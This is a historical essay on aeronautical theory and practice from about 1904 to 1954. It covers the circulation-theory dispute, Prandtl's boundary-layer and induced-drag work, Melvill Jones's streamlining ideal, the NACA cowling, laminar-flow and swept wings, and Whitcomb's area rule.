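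The British already knew the idea of circulation. Rayleigh had used it in the 1870s to explain why a spinning tennis ball swerves. *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's summary of Bloor's project, states that the British knew of the German work and found it unattractive. According to a review of Bloor's book in the magazine *Flying*, they could not get access to German research during the First World War. Both accounts can be true, because Kutta and Joukowski published before 1914, while Prandtl's group did much of its work on wings after that.

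The main British objection rested on a theorem that an ideal fluid that starts without circulation can never acquire any. The circulation theory therefore seemed to explain lift by something that could not happen in the fluid it assumed. Real air has friction, but the critics argued that a proper theory should then include friction from the start, using the Navier–Stokes equations.

Leonard Bairstow, one of the leading critics, proposed to do that at a congress in London in June 1923. *The Enigma of Aerofoil 3* (Johnson, 2012) quotes a passage from Bloor's book in which Bairstow said that lift and drag should follow from these equations "without recourse to experiment". But nobody could solve them for a wing. Two years later the engineer Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing lifts.

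The British had a better case against the circulation theory than this suggests. Lanchester had already conceded in 1907 that flight in a frictionless fluid might be "theoretically impossible", and Liu (2023) still argues in *Can lift be generated in a steady inviscid flow?* that friction is necessary for lift. Discontinuous flow was also a reasonable model of a stalled wing. Stalls killed pilots, so a theory that covered them, if anyone could have produced one, would have been more useful than one that worked only at small angles of attack.

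But circulation can arise round a wing in air without violating the theorem. When a wing starts to move, the air begins to whip round the trailing edge, and friction makes it roll up into a vortex, which the stream carries away. The vortex and the wing have equal and opposite circulations, so the total is still zero. Friction is needed to set up the circulation, but the lift can then be calculated quite accurately by ignoring friction. Sayers gave much of this explanation in 1923, and added that some of the theory's critics admitted its results were surprisingly accurate.

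Researchers at Göttingen were more willing to use an assumption they could not fully justify. Prandtl was trained as an engineer, and the mathematician Felix Klein had brought him to the university from the technical college at Hannover. In *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*, Prandtl argued that friction forces in air are usually very small, and that we have to neglect them "unless we wish to do without the mathematical treatment". He concentrated on the small angles at which aeroplanes normally fly. His boundary-layer theory also gave him reason to think that friction mattered mainly close to the surface.

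Bloor explains the difference by the two groups' training and institutions. Cambridge taught people to deduce results from the basic laws of physics, while the German technical colleges valued methods that gave engineers usable answers. He applies the same kind of explanation to the German success as to the British failure. In *Reply to Christopher Norris* (2014), he denies that this means treating the two theories as equally good.

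His account explains well why people who had read the same papers drew different conclusions. It works less well for individuals. Bairstow had studied at the Royal College of Science in London, not at Cambridge, while Hermann Glauert and Geoffrey Taylor, who did much to change British minds, were both Cambridge men. The two countries were also at war for four years, so they differed in more than education, and a comparison of only two groups cannot show how much each difference mattered.

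### The tests that ended the dispute

Glauert, whose father was German, worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. After the war he studied the Göttingen work closely and became its main British advocate. He could point to practical successes. By 1923, Sayers reported, the theory could predict how changing a wing's span would affect its performance, and the calculations agreed very closely with model tests.

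Such agreement did not prove that air circulates round a wing, so L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams measured the flow directly, using a model wing that spanned a wind tunnel. From the speed and direction of the air at many points, they calculated the circulation along closed paths round the wing and found that ρ × V × Γ agreed well with the measured lift.

Taylor reviewed their paper for the Royal Society and recommended publishing it in full (*Referee's report by Geoffrey Ingram Taylor*, 1925). He also wrote an appendix on the connection between lift and circulation, which Chapman approved the same month (*Referee's report by Sydney Chapman*, 1925). Taylor showed that Joukowski's rule still holds, to a good approximation, for a wing with a wake in real air, as long as the path used to calculate the circulation crosses the wake at right angles to the stream. This answered much of the British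 objection, because the rule no longer depended on the air being an ideal fluid.

The paper and appendix came out in 1926, the same year as Glauert's textbook on wings and propellers. British opinion changed at about that time, although nobody had solved Bairstow's equations. By 1930 Southwell was saying that "the kernel of all we yet know of fundamental aerodynamic theory" had been available in 1914.

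### What aircraft designers lost

Wartime designers made rapid progress without the theory. The University of Southampton's *Waterloo warfare and wind tunnels* (2015) contrasts the simple machines that the British took to France in 1914 with the SE5a fighter, which could cruise at 20,000 feet by the end of 1917. Much of the improvement came from stronger engines. Each side also copied or countered the other's innovations, and losses of airmen in combat exposed the bad designs.

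Designers' ignorance of the theory did show in the shape of their wings. Starr, in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a review of Bloor's book, writes that designers outside Germany kept to thin, concave wing sections, which were inefficient and left little room for a strong internal structure. Kutta's and Joukowski's work alone probably would not have corrected this, because a thick wing's great aerodynamic advantage is that it can reach a higher angle before stalling, and their theory could not predict stalls. Small, slow wind tunnels also made thin sections look better than they were at full size.

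Designers also lost time on testing. Most aeroplanes of the war were biplanes, whose two wings interfere with each other, so a designer had to test a model of each new arrangement. Tests of wingspan could be misleading, because a longer model came closer to the tunnel walls, which affected the result. Sayers wrote that designers could now correct for the walls and estimate a biplane's performance from tests on a single wing.

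But these calculations needed Prandtl's theory of wings of finite span, which he published only in 1918 and 1919. British designers could not have made them in 1914, even if the Advisory Committee had accepted the work of Kutta, Joukowski and Lanchester. The committee's resistance probably hindered designers more in the early 1920s, when the German results were available and they could have replaced many of their tests with calculations.

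## When Prandtl's theories became indispensable

Prandtl's interest in friction began in 1901, when, as a young engineer in a machine factory, he had to improve a system of tubes that sucked shavings and dust away from the workbenches. Eckert (2017), in *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany*, describes how Prandtl traced the system's wasted power to places where a tube widened and the air came away from the wall. He redesigned the joints, and his firm patented the result. He kept wondering why a stream should leave a wall instead of following it, and found an answer three years later.

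### Friction in a thin layer

Air sticks to any surface it touches, including a wing. Prandtl (1904), in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity*, proposed that a very short distance from the wing, the air already moves at its normal speed. Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, is so weak in air that it matters only where neighbouring layers move at very different speeds. Near a wing, this happens only in the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface, called the boundary layer.

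To estimate the layer's thickness, suppose that air flows at 30 metres a second along a flat plate. In a time t, the effect of friction spreads outwards by about √(ν × t), where ν is the viscosity of air divided by its density, or 0.000015 square metres a second. The air takes 1/30 of a second to travel one metre, so by then friction has spread:

√(0.000015 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.0007 metres

Prandtl's student Heinrich Blasius published a detailed solution for the flow in 1908. In it, the air reaches 99 per cent of its full speed at about five times this distance, so the layer is about 3.5 millimetres thick one metre along the plate.

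This figure is for a smooth, or laminar, layer, in which the air moves in orderly sheets. Further along a surface, the layer usually becomes turbulent, thickens and creates much more friction. In experiments by the Dutch physicist J. M. Burgers, the layer became turbulent at a point equivalent here to 5 to 25 centimetres from the front edge, depending on how steady the oncoming air was. A turbulent layer would be about 2 centimetres thick after a metre.

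Because the layer is so thin, engineers can calculate the flow in it. In the full Navier–Stokes equations, the flow at each point depends on the flow everywhere else, including downstream, so engineers have to solve for the whole flow at once. Inside the layer, the speed changes far more quickly from top to bottom than along the surface, and the pressure is almost the same at the top as at the bottom, so Prandtl could drop several terms. As Anderson explains in Physics Today, an engineer can solve the shorter equations step by step, starting where the air first meets the body and working downstream. Engineers get the pressure from the ideal-fluid calculation for the air outside the layer, and the friction from the speeds close to the surface.

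### Why the flow breaks away

Towards the back of a wing or a ball, the passing air slows and its pressure rises. Air outside the boundary layer is moving fast enough to push on into the higher pressure. Air inside the layer has lost much of its speed to friction, so it stops and then flows backwards. The air arriving behind it has to go round this obstruction, and the whole stream separates from the surface.

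Prandtl tested the idea in a water tank about a metre and a half long, using a paddle wheel to drive the water and flakes of a shiny mineral to make the flow visible. He cut a slot in one side of a cylinder and sucked a little water in through it to remove the slow layer on that side. The stream then followed the cylinder closely as far as the slot instead of breaking away.

A wing stalls when the airflow separates from its upper surface. As the wing tilts further, the pressure along that surface rises more steeply, until the boundary layer can no longer move against the rising pressure.

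Prandtl's boundary-layer theory explains why blunt bodies have so much drag. Behind a ball or a round wire, the separated flow leaves a wide wake at low pressure, so the air pushes much harder on the front than on the back. A long, tapering tail makes the pressure rise gently enough for the flow to stay attached. A streamlined strut can have no more drag than a round wire a tenth as thick, so the many wires on the biplanes of the time added a lot of drag.

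The theory also explained a result that had looked like a mistake. In 1912 Prandtl's group at Göttingen measured much more drag on a sphere than Gustave Eiffel had found in Paris, and supposed that Eiffel had left out a factor of two. Eiffel repeated his tests and found that the drag dropped suddenly above a certain speed, which the Göttingen wind tunnel had not reached. Prandtl realised that the boundary layer was becoming turbulent. A turbulent layer mixes in faster air from outside, so it follows the sphere further round and leaves a narrower wake. In 1914, Eckert reports, Prandtl confirmed this by fixing a thin wire round a sphere, which made the layer turbulent and reduced the drag. Hardly anyone would have tried to reduce drag this way without the theory.

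The theory spread slowly, however. Anderson points out that Horace Lamb's standard textbook on fluid motion gave the boundary layer one paragraph in 1924 and an entire section in 1932.

### The drag that comes from lift

Prandtl's other important theory was about wings with ends. The pressure is higher below a wing than above it, so air flows outwards underneath, round the tips and inwards on top. This leaves a trail of rotating air behind each half of the wing, which rolls up into a vortex. The air between the two vortices moves downwards, including the air around the wing.

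The wing therefore flies through air that is sinking slightly. Its lift acts at right angles to this sinking stream, so the lift leans backwards a little, and engineers call the backward part of the force induced drag. This drag would exist even if air had no friction, because the wing keeps setting new air in motion.

Prandtl found it hard to turn this picture into a formula, because the answer depends on how the lift is spread along the wing. After various attempts, he discovered that the mathematics becomes simple if a graph of the lift from tip to tip has the shape of half an ellipse. The air then sinks at the same speed, w, all along the wing:

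w = 2 × lift ÷ (π × ρ × V × b²)

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the speed of flight and b the span. The lift leans back by the angle w ÷ V, so:

induced drag = lift × w ÷ V = lift² ÷ (π × ½ρV² × b²)

An elliptical lift distribution gives the least induced drag for a given lift, span and speed. At the same lift and speed, this minimum drag is inversely proportional to the square of the span. For wings of equal area, the square of the span is proportional to the aspect ratio, so an aspect ratio of 10 gives six-tenths of the induced drag of an aspect ratio of 6.

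Suppose an aeroplane weighing 12,000 newtons (about 1.2 tonnes) has 24 square metres of wing, and the air weighs 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre.

| | Aspect ratio 6 | Aspect ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 12 metres | 15.5 metres |
| Induced drag at 40 metres a second | 332 newtons | 199 newtons |
| Induced drag at 80 metres a second | 83 newtons | 50 newtons |

The longer wing saves 133 newtons at the lower speed but only 33 at the higher, where friction and other drag are four times as great. A long, narrow wing is therefore most valuable for climbing and for slow, economical flight. But it is heavier for the same strength, so a designer can't choose the span from this formula alone.

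In 1901 the Wrights had measured the advantage of long, narrow wings but could not calculate it. Prandtl's group tested wings with the same cross-section and aspect ratios from 1 to 7, then used the formula to convert all the results to an aspect ratio of 5. The converted results fell close to a single curve, although Prandtl did not expect the theory to be accurate for a square wing. An engineer could now test a cross-section at one aspect ratio and calculate its drag at the others.

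Prandtl also used the theory to explain why many early aeroplanes could fly only near the ground. The ground keeps the air from sinking freely, which reduces induced drag, and these aeroplanes' engines were too weak to overcome the greater drag higher up.

Eckert writes that Prandtl's theory resulted from measurements of hundreds of wing sections, which his group made under wartime contracts, so the theory did not simply come before the practice it improved. When an aircraft manufacturer asked Prandtl in May 1918 where to read about it, Prandtl answered that he had presented it only in lectures and seminars.

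### How the theories reached designers

The cantilever wing, one of the most important changes in wing design, began without Prandtl's theories. It is supported from inside, so it needs no struts or wires, but it has to be thick enough to hold a strong spar. Hugo Junkers flew a metal monoplane with thick cantilever wings in December 1915, before Prandtl had published his wing theory. Anthony Fokker's company used thick wings on fighters in 1917 and 1918, and its chief designer, Reinhold Platz, was a welder by training. Tests at Göttingen helped show that thick sections worked well, and boundary-layer theory helped explain why they stall later than thin ones. The air turns more gently round a thick, rounded front edge.

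Ackroyd (2002), in *The United Kingdom's contributions to the development of aeronautics*, writes that the ideas of Kutta, Joukowski and Prandtl pointed "inevitably" to the streamlined monoplane. The theory of induced drag does not support so strong a claim, because it slightly favours a biplane over a monoplane of the same span and weight. The better argument for the monoplane was that it could be built without struts and wires. Designers could measure the drag of struts and wires without any theory, though Prandtl's work on separation explained why it was so large.

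The United States got the wing theory quickly. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) asked Prandtl for a full account and published short versions in 1920 and the complete Report 116 in 1922. It also hired Max Munk, who had worked on the theory as an assistant at Göttingen. In 1922 Munk published a method for calculating the lift of a thin wing section from the curve of its centre line.

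Munk's other great contribution was to propose testing models in a wind tunnel filled with compressed air. Small, slow models had misled designers because the flow round a model matches the flow round a full-sized wing only if both have the same Reynolds number, which is the speed multiplied by the size and divided by the kinematic viscosity, ν. At 20 atmospheres the air is 20 times as dense, so ν is a twentieth of its usual value, and a one-twentieth-scale model tested at the aeroplane's own speed has the same Reynolds number as the full-sized aeroplane.

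The NACA used this tunnel for parameter variation. Munk and Elton Miller reported on a systematic series of 27 wing sections in 1925, and Eastman Jacobs and two colleagues followed with 78 related sections in 1933. Designers could calculate the induced drag, but they still took the drag of the section itself from tables of measurements.

### How much power aeroplanes wasted

By the late 1920s, designers knew that streamlining helped, but few could say how much. The Cambridge professor Melvill Jones thought that aeroplanes wasted power. In *The Streamline Aeroplane* (1929), a lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, he calculated how much power an aeroplane would need if the air never separated from it.

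A perfectly streamlined aeroplane would have only induced drag and the friction of air on its surface. Melvill Jones calculated the induced drag from Prandtl's theory. No theory gave the friction on curved surfaces, so he compared measurements on wings and airship models with measurements on thin flat plates. Well-shaped bodies had about the same drag as a flat plate with the same surface area, so he used the friction on a plate as his estimate.

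His formulas, which Hansen, Kinney and colleagues (2007), in *The Wind and Beyond*, reprint, give the following horsepower for each 1,000 pounds of a typical biplane at 120 miles an hour, allowing for a propeller that is 75 per cent efficient:

induced drag 7 + surface friction 20 = 27 horsepower

Ordinary aeroplanes of the time used about 75, so nearly two-thirds of their power went into stirring up air that a better shape would have left undisturbed. Melvill Jones applied the same calculation to large airliners such as the Argosy. If perfectly streamlined, they could have flown at their existing top speed on a third of the power, or about 60 miles an hour faster on the same power.

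The figure mattered because no single improvement looked worth much trouble. A better undercarriage might reduce total drag by 20 per cent, which would add only 7 per cent to the speed. A designer could reject that, then a better radiator, then smoother struts, and never notice that together they would transform the aeroplane.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Bennett Melvill Jones*, a member of the audience compared the result to the Carnot cycle. The comparison is good because Carnot and Melvill Jones both gave engineers an ideal for judging real machines. But Carnot had proved that no engine could do better than his, while Melvill Jones said only that a streamlined aeroplane should not need more power than his estimate, and expected that it might need less.

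C. C. Walker, chief engineer of de Havilland, had checked the idea on the firm's aeroplanes. An ordinary commercial machine reached 60 to 67 per cent of its ideal speed, and a small racing monoplane just over 80 per cent. These figures look better than Melvill Jones's, but the power needed to overcome friction grows with the cube of the speed, so 67 per cent in speed corresponds to only 30 per cent in power. Walker also saw that the standard was flawed, because the ideal allowed for friction on whatever surface an aeroplane had. A designer could therefore improve the score by enclosing awkward parts in large, smooth boxes, even if this made the aeroplane slower.

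Hansen and colleagues credit the lecture with the first widespread conversion of aeronautical engineers to streamlining. Some designers were already building streamlined aircraft. The Curtiss R2C-1, an American racing biplane of 1923, had less zero-lift drag relative to its wing area than the DC-3 airliner of the 1930s. The self-taught designer Jack Northrop gave the Lockheed Vega of the late 1920s a smooth plywood body and cantilever wings because it seemed "pretty obvious" that a clean shape would need less power. Lockheed's president had worried that customers would not trust a wing without struts. Northrop's success shows that a good designer could build a streamlined aeroplane without Melvill Jones's calculation, but it does not show how he could have known how much more drag he could remove.

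### A cowling found by testing

Air-cooled engines were among the largest sources of drag because their cylinders stuck out into the wind. In late 1927 NACA engineers put a small Sperry Messenger aeroplane in a new wind tunnel large enough to hold it, and found that the exposed cylinders caused 17 per cent of its drag. Covering the cylinders was the obvious remedy, but engineers generally expected this to make the engine overheat.

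Fred Weick and his colleagues tried one cover after another on a full-size engine, and measured both the drag and the cooling. The successful design enclosed the whole engine, let in air at the front and guided it past the hottest parts of the cylinders. In February 1929 a Lockheed Air Express fitted with the new cowling reached 177 miles an hour, compared with 157 without it. If the engine delivered the same useful power both times, the drag at any given speed had fallen by about 30 per cent:

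1 − (157 ÷ 177)³ ≈ 0.30

The cowling was one of the largest improvements of the period, and Weick's team found it mainly by systematic testing. They had no theory that could predict the flow through a hot engine and around the body behind it. When they put cowlings on a three-engined Fokker, the gain in speed was very disappointing. They suspected that the engines' position beneath the wing was the cause, so they tested models with the engine in 21 places. Prandtl's work could explain why a bare cylinder had so much drag, but the team could not have used it to work out the shape of the cowling or the best place for the engine.

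### A wing designed from theory

The design of laminar-flow wings, by contrast, relied on theory. According to Melvill Jones's formulas, a turbulent boundary layer on a wing can cause several times as much friction as a laminar one. Theory and experiment both suggested that a boundary layer tends to stay laminar while the pressure along the surface is falling. In the late 1930s, Jacobs and his NACA colleagues therefore chose a pressure distribution that would keep falling over at least the front half of the wing, then calculated the shape that would produce it. The thickest part of the resulting wing was much further back than usual.

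In a wind tunnel with very steady air, smooth models of laminar-flow wings had about half the drag of ordinary ones. The North American Mustang, designed in 1940, was the first fighter to use a laminar-flow wing section. But aeroplanes in service had rivets, joints, chipped paint and dead insects on their wings. Even a tiny bump can make the boundary layer turbulent, so most of these aeroplanes got little of the laminar flow their designers had hoped for.

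The theory described the airflow correctly, and glider designers later got much longer stretches of laminar flow from smooth glass-fibre wings. The NACA's calculations did not account for how accurately a wartime factory could build a wing or how clean a squadron could keep it. The Mustang was still an excellent aeroplane. Its wing worked well at high speed, although that was not the section's main purpose, and its designers had also taken great care to reduce drag elsewhere on the aircraft.

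### What designers could no longer do without

Nobody needed Prandtl's theories to build a good aeroplane in 1918. Flying reports that manufacturers had produced tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about why wings worked. In the 1920s a designer could still have chosen a wingspan by testing one model after another, so the theory of induced drag was never strictly indispensable. But working without it became expensive and put manufacturers at a disadvantage against competitors.

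By about 1930, designers needed Prandtl's wing theory to choose a span efficiently and to predict how a new aeroplane would climb and cruise. In August 1929 Aviation Week described the theory of induced drag as "very popular lately" as a way of looking at performance, and printed the formulas in a form meant for designers. *Applied wing theory* (1932), an American textbook, took Report 116 as its foundation. *Drag Analysis of Civil Aeroplanes* (1936) stated that most designers were by then believed to separate the unavoidable drag of their aeroplanes from the rest. Designers also needed an ideal like Melvill Jones's to judge whether more streamlining was worth the money, because tests on existing aeroplanes could not show how good an aeroplane might become.

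Laminar-flow wing sections, from about 1938, are the clearest case of designers needing theory to find a shape. Engineers might eventually have reached a similar shape by moving the thickest part of a wing backwards in small steps, but in an ordinary, turbulent wind tunnel they would have seen little benefit and had no reason to continue. For the shape of a cowling, the join between a wing and a body, or the exact angle at which a wing stalls, designers in the 1930s still had to build and test models.

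## Swept wings and flight near the speed of sound

Streamlining cannot remove all the avoidable drag on an aircraft flying near the speed of sound. That speed is about 760 miles an hour at sea level and 660 in the cold air at 36,000 feet. Engineers express an aircraft's speed in this range as a Mach number, which is its speed divided by the speed of sound. At 36,000 feet, Mach 0.85 is about 560 miles an hour.

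Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it can reach the speed of sound while the aircraft is flying well below that speed. A pocket of supersonic air forms above the wing and ends in a shock wave, a very thin layer in which the air abruptly slows down and its pressure jumps. The shock wave turns some of the air's kinetic energy into heat, which causes drag. The jump in pressure can also stop the slow air in the boundary layer and make the flow separate from the wing, as in a stall. The shock strengthens quickly as the aircraft accelerates, so the wing's drag can increase several times over within a small range of speeds.

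### Why sweeping a wing helps

If air blows straight across a very long wing with a constant cross-section, sliding the wing lengthwise doesn't change the pressures on it, apart from the effects of friction, because each part of the wing has the same shape as the part it replaces. The sliding makes the air meet the wing at a slant, as it does on a swept wing. The pressures on a swept wing therefore depend only on the part of the airspeed at right angles to its leading edge.

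For a wing swept back by 35 degrees and flying at Mach 0.85, this part is:

0.85 × cos 35° = 0.85 × 0.819 ≈ 0.70

The wing behaves as a straight one would at Mach 0.70. If a straight wing's drag rises steeply at Mach 0.75, the swept wing's should not do so until about Mach 0.92 (0.75 ÷ 0.819). Real wings gain less because the air near the fuselage and wingtips does not flow as it would over an infinitely long wing.

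Sweep also reduces the greatest lift a wing can produce at a given speed. Lift grows with the square of the airspeed, and only the part of the airspeed at right angles to the wing counts, so the maximum lift falls to 0.819², or about 67 per cent, of that of an unswept wing. The aircraft would have to land about 22 per cent faster. A slow aircraft would have this disadvantage without any reduction in drag.

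### Busemann's forgotten paper

Max Munk had used this principle in a 1924 NACA paper on the stability of wings at low speeds. Adolf Busemann, a German aerodynamicist of Prandtl's school, applied it to drag at high speeds. He presented the idea in 1935 at the Volta Congress, a meeting in Rome on high-speed flight, when the world speed record was about 440 miles an hour.

Busemann considered only wings for which the component of airspeed at right angles to the leading edge was still supersonic. At Mach 1.5, for example, a sweep of 35 degrees reduces this component only to Mach 1.23. Such a wing has less drag than a straight one but still makes shock waves. Vincenti (2005), in *Robert Thomas Jones*, suggests that people took little notice of his work because these speeds seemed far from practical.

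The American aerodynamicist Robert T. Jones, who later discovered the effect for himself, writes in his memorial *Adolf Busemann* that the Italian scientist Luigi Crocco sketched an aeroplane with swept wings and a swept propeller at a dinner at the congress, and labelled it "the airplane of the future". Jones adds that when American investigators questioned Busemann in 1945, five of the people in the room had been at that dinner. They all remembered the sketch but had forgotten about swept wings in the meantime.

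German researchers had continued the work. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Swept Wings and the B-47 Bomber*, Albert Betz and Ludwig Bölkow tested swept-wing models in a wind tunnel in 1939 for the aircraft manufacturer Messerschmitt. The tests showed that swept wings would allow higher speeds, and the company kept testing them throughout the war. Busemann also extended his theory to wings swept enough that the airspeed at right angles to the wing was below the speed of sound.

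### Jones's discovery and the doubts about it

Jones had left university after a year. He was operating a lift in a congressional office building when he began attending Munk's evening classes in aerodynamics, and in 1934 he got a temporary job at the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia.

In August 1944 a weapons manufacturer asked Jones about a dart-shaped missile with a narrow triangular wing. Prandtl's wing theory did not work for a wing with such a short span, so Jones adapted a method that Munk had used for airships. The result was so simple that he thought "nobody would be interested in it", and he put it in a drawer. Early in 1945 he was working with the more complicated equations for high-speed flow and arrived at the same formulas, which suggested that the speed of sound made no difference for a very slender wing.

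Jones looked for a physical reason and remembered Munk's paper of 1924. He realised that a wing with enough sweep could fly faster than sound and still behave like a wing flying below the speed of sound. At Mach 1.5, with a sweep of 60 degrees, the airspeed at right angles to the leading edge is only 1.5 × 0.5, or Mach 0.75.

Jones was explaining the idea to army engineers by mid-February 1945, more than two months before American investigators found the German data. *Thinking Obliquely* (Larrimer, 2013) also quotes a statement by Jones claiming the invention, and a witness dated the statement to 27 February. Jones and Busemann therefore made the discovery independently, although both relied on a principle Munk had published.

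On 5 March Jones asked for tests. His report then went to an editorial committee under Theodore Theodorsen, one of Langley's leading theorists. According to NASA's history of the laboratory (2023), Theodorsen asked Jones to replace the "hocus-pocus" with "real mathematics" and called the idea "a snare and a delusion". The committee accepted Jones's theory of slender wings but rejected the part about sweep. Theodorsen thought supersonic and subsonic flow were so different in kind that they could hardly exist together around one wing.

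Experiments settled the argument. Robert Gilruth's flight research group tested wings on aircraft and on bodies dropped from a great height. By the end of May, the group had found that sweep could reduce drag by a factor of almost four, which was too much to dismiss as measurement error. Jones later gave an even larger figure, writing that at Mach 1 a wing swept 45 degrees could have as little as a tenth of the drag of a straight one.

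The NACA issued the report confidentially on 21 June. Theodorsen still disagreed with it and refused to help edit it. Shortly before the report came out, one of Jones's colleagues found a 1942 British translation of Busemann's paper in Langley's library.

### Schairer's letter and the B-47

George Schairer, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, went to Germany in the spring of 1945 with a group of scientists under Theodore von Kármán, who had attended the Volta Congress. They debated Jones's proposal for much of the 26-hour flight and, according to Larrimer, had decided it was correct by the time they landed. In early May, at Busemann's institute in Braunschweig, investigators found a large collection of unpublished wind-tunnel results on swept wings.

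That month, Schairer sent his colleagues at Boeing a handwritten letter that included a calculation for a wing swept by 29 degrees. The Seattle Times' *George Schairer, 91, key in launching Boeing's jet age* (2004) describes the letter as a landmark of the jet age. Boeing was then designing a jet bomber to fly at more than 500 miles an hour, and its first design was little more than an ordinary straight-winged bomber with jet engines.

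Boeing's engineers began changing their model almost at once. The company owned the only private high-speed wind tunnel in the United States, so they could test the idea immediately. They chose a sweep of 35 degrees based on limited data. In October the army rejected their new design because the engines sat on top of the fuselage, where a fire would be dangerous. The engineers then hung the engines below the wings in pods on forward-slanting struts, which also kept drag low. This arrangement did not come from the theory of sweep, but most later jet airliners copied it along with the swept wing.

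The B-47 bomber first flew in December 1947, and manufacturers built more than 2,000. Another account, by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, says that Boeing's wind-tunnel tests had already shown that a straight wing wasted some of the jets' power. Theory therefore supplied the remedy for a problem that tests had revealed. But the Commission also writes that nobody acted on Jones's work until the German results confirmed it, so theory alone did not persuade a manufacturer.

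### Why trial and error would have missed it

The swept wing is the clearest case in aviation of theory coming first. Busemann calculated its advantage twelve years before any aircraft reached the relevant speeds in level flight. Before jet engines made such speeds practical, a designer who tried sweeping a wing would have raised the aircraft's landing speed without reducing its drag, so trial and error, as with radio, would have given no sign that the idea worked. Theory also predicted trouble with straight wings at speeds not yet reached, which is close to what Edward Constant calls a presumptive anomaly.

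Designers had been building swept wings since before the First World War, but for other reasons. Sweep moves part of the wing backwards, which can correct an aircraft's balance. It also puts the wingtips behind the centre of gravity, where they can act as a tail, so designers used it on tailless aircraft. These aircraft flew too slowly for anyone to notice that sweep delays the rise in drag near the speed of sound.

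Even the Messerschmitt Me 262 is a doubtful example of the research's influence, although the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission presents the German jet fighter as an early result of it. Its designers swept the wings by about 18 degrees mainly to correct the aircraft's balance. Since the cosine of 18 degrees is 0.95, the sweep could have raised the speed at which drag climbs by about 5 per cent at most.

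An aircraft could fly faster than sound without swept wings. In March 1945 the army ordered the Bell X-1, a research aircraft, with straight wings. The army, Bell and the NACA all knew something of Jones's idea, but nobody had yet tested it. Gilruth argued for very thin wings, because air speeds up less as it passes over them. The X-1 first flew with wings whose thickness was 8 per cent of their width from front to back, and it passed Mach 1 in October 1947.

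But the X-1 had a rocket engine, and fuel made up about two-thirds of its weight. A larger aircraft carried it to 30,000 feet and released it, because it could not have reached the required speed after taking off from the ground. The B-47 had to carry bombs for 2,500 miles without refuelling, so its designers could not rely on more power to overcome high drag.

The history of the swept wing only partly fits the linear model. In Germany, theory led to tests and then to designs within a few years. In the United States, several leading aerodynamicists heard the theory in 1935 but did nothing with it until they had engines that made it useful.

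### Wind tunnels that could pass the speed of sound

Sweep is useful because it keeps the flow over the wing away from Mach 1, where the simple theories fail. For a thin wing, for instance, Hermann Glauert's correction of 1928 multiplies the pressures at low speed by:

1 ÷ √(1 − M²)

The Prandtl-Glauert factor is 1.4 at Mach 0.7, 2.3 at Mach 0.9 and infinite at Mach 1. More exact equations existed, but nobody could solve them for a whole aircraft.

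Ordinary wind tunnels failed at almost the same speeds. Air has to speed up to pass between a model and the tunnel's walls. Once it reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest point, the tunnel chokes, and extra fan power cannot push the air through any faster. At Mach 0.8 this happens if the model blocks about 3.7 per cent of the tunnel, and at Mach 0.95 if it blocks only 0.2 per cent. Engineers at Langley therefore used tiny models. They also dropped test bodies from bombers, attached small wings to a diving fighter, and launched models on rockets. Wallace reports in *The Whitcomb Area Rule* that a rocket test cost about a hundred times as much as a wind tunnel test.

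In 1946 the Langley physicist Ray Wright was trying to reduce the distortion that wind tunnels cause in the flow round a model. Solid walls distort the flow in one way, and an open jet of air without walls distorts it in the opposite way. Wright calculated that the two distortions should cancel if narrow slots made up about 12 per cent of the tunnel's walls. Italian and German researchers had already tested partly open tunnels and had obtained data up to about Mach 0.94.

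Wright wanted more accurate results below the speed of sound. In early 1947 his colleagues tested a small slotted tunnel, which choked at Mach 0.97. When one of the engineers then took out the model and turned up the power to see what would happen, the air passed smoothly through the speed of sound.

Antonio Ferri, an Italian expert on high-speed flow, doubted that the tunnel could give valid results at Mach 1 with models of a useful size, and Busemann, who had moved to Langley after the war, also had objections. John Stack, who ran the high-speed tunnels, went ahead anyway. Wright's calculations were not accurate enough to give the final shape of the slots in a large tunnel, so he and two engineers spent seven months reshaping them by hand. The tunnel began regular work in October 1950. The slots came from theory, but an unplanned test had led to the tunnel's use at the speed of sound, and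 the smooth flow was largely the result of craft.

### Whitcomb's area rule

Richard Whitcomb, one of the engineers who had shaped the slots, was trying to reduce the drag of swept wings attached to a fuselage. In his tests in 1949 and 1950, the drag of the whole model had been much higher than theory predicted for the wing and the body added together.

In the slotted tunnel, Whitcomb could study the flow near Mach 1 directly. He measured forces and pressures, stuck small tufts to the models to show where the flow was disturbed, and used a photographic method that makes shock waves visible. The photographs showed unexpected shock waves, including one near the back edge of the wing, and the disturbed air reached much farther from the model than people had thought.

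In late 1951 Busemann gave a talk that helped Whitcomb explain this. At low speeds, a stream of air narrows as it speeds up, which leaves room for the air beside it. Near the speed of sound the stream can hardly narrow, for the same reason that a tiny model can choke a wind tunnel. Busemann told the engineers to think of the air as a set of pipes of fixed width, and of themselves as pipefitters. Because the pipes can't narrow, an aircraft has to push them aside, which disturbs the air a long way out.

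A few weeks later, Whitcomb realised from this that the extra drag near Mach 1 depends mainly on how the aircraft's total cross-sectional area, including the wings and tail, changes from nose to tail. That area should grow and shrink smoothly. Since wings add a lot of area suddenly, a designer can compensate by narrowing the fuselage where they join it.

Suppose a round fuselage is 1.6 metres across, which gives it an area of about 2.0 square metres, and at one point the wings add 0.5 square metres. To keep the total the same, the fuselage at that point should have an area of 1.5 square metres, and so a diameter of:

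√(4 × 1.5 ÷ π) ≈ 1.4 metres

Whitcomb tested models with narrowed waists in early 1952. For straight and triangular wings, the narrowing removed about 60 per cent of the extra drag that the wings caused near the speed of sound.

Convair needed this result for its new fighter, the F-102. The air force required the aircraft to fly faster than sound in level flight, but Langley's tests suggested that it would not, and test flights in early 1954 confirmed this. Convair rebuilt the aircraft with a narrow waist, and the new version passed Mach 1 that December. NASA and Wallace both credit the area rule with raising its speed by about 25 per cent. This probably overstates the rule's effect, because the new version also had a sharper nose and a more powerful engine.

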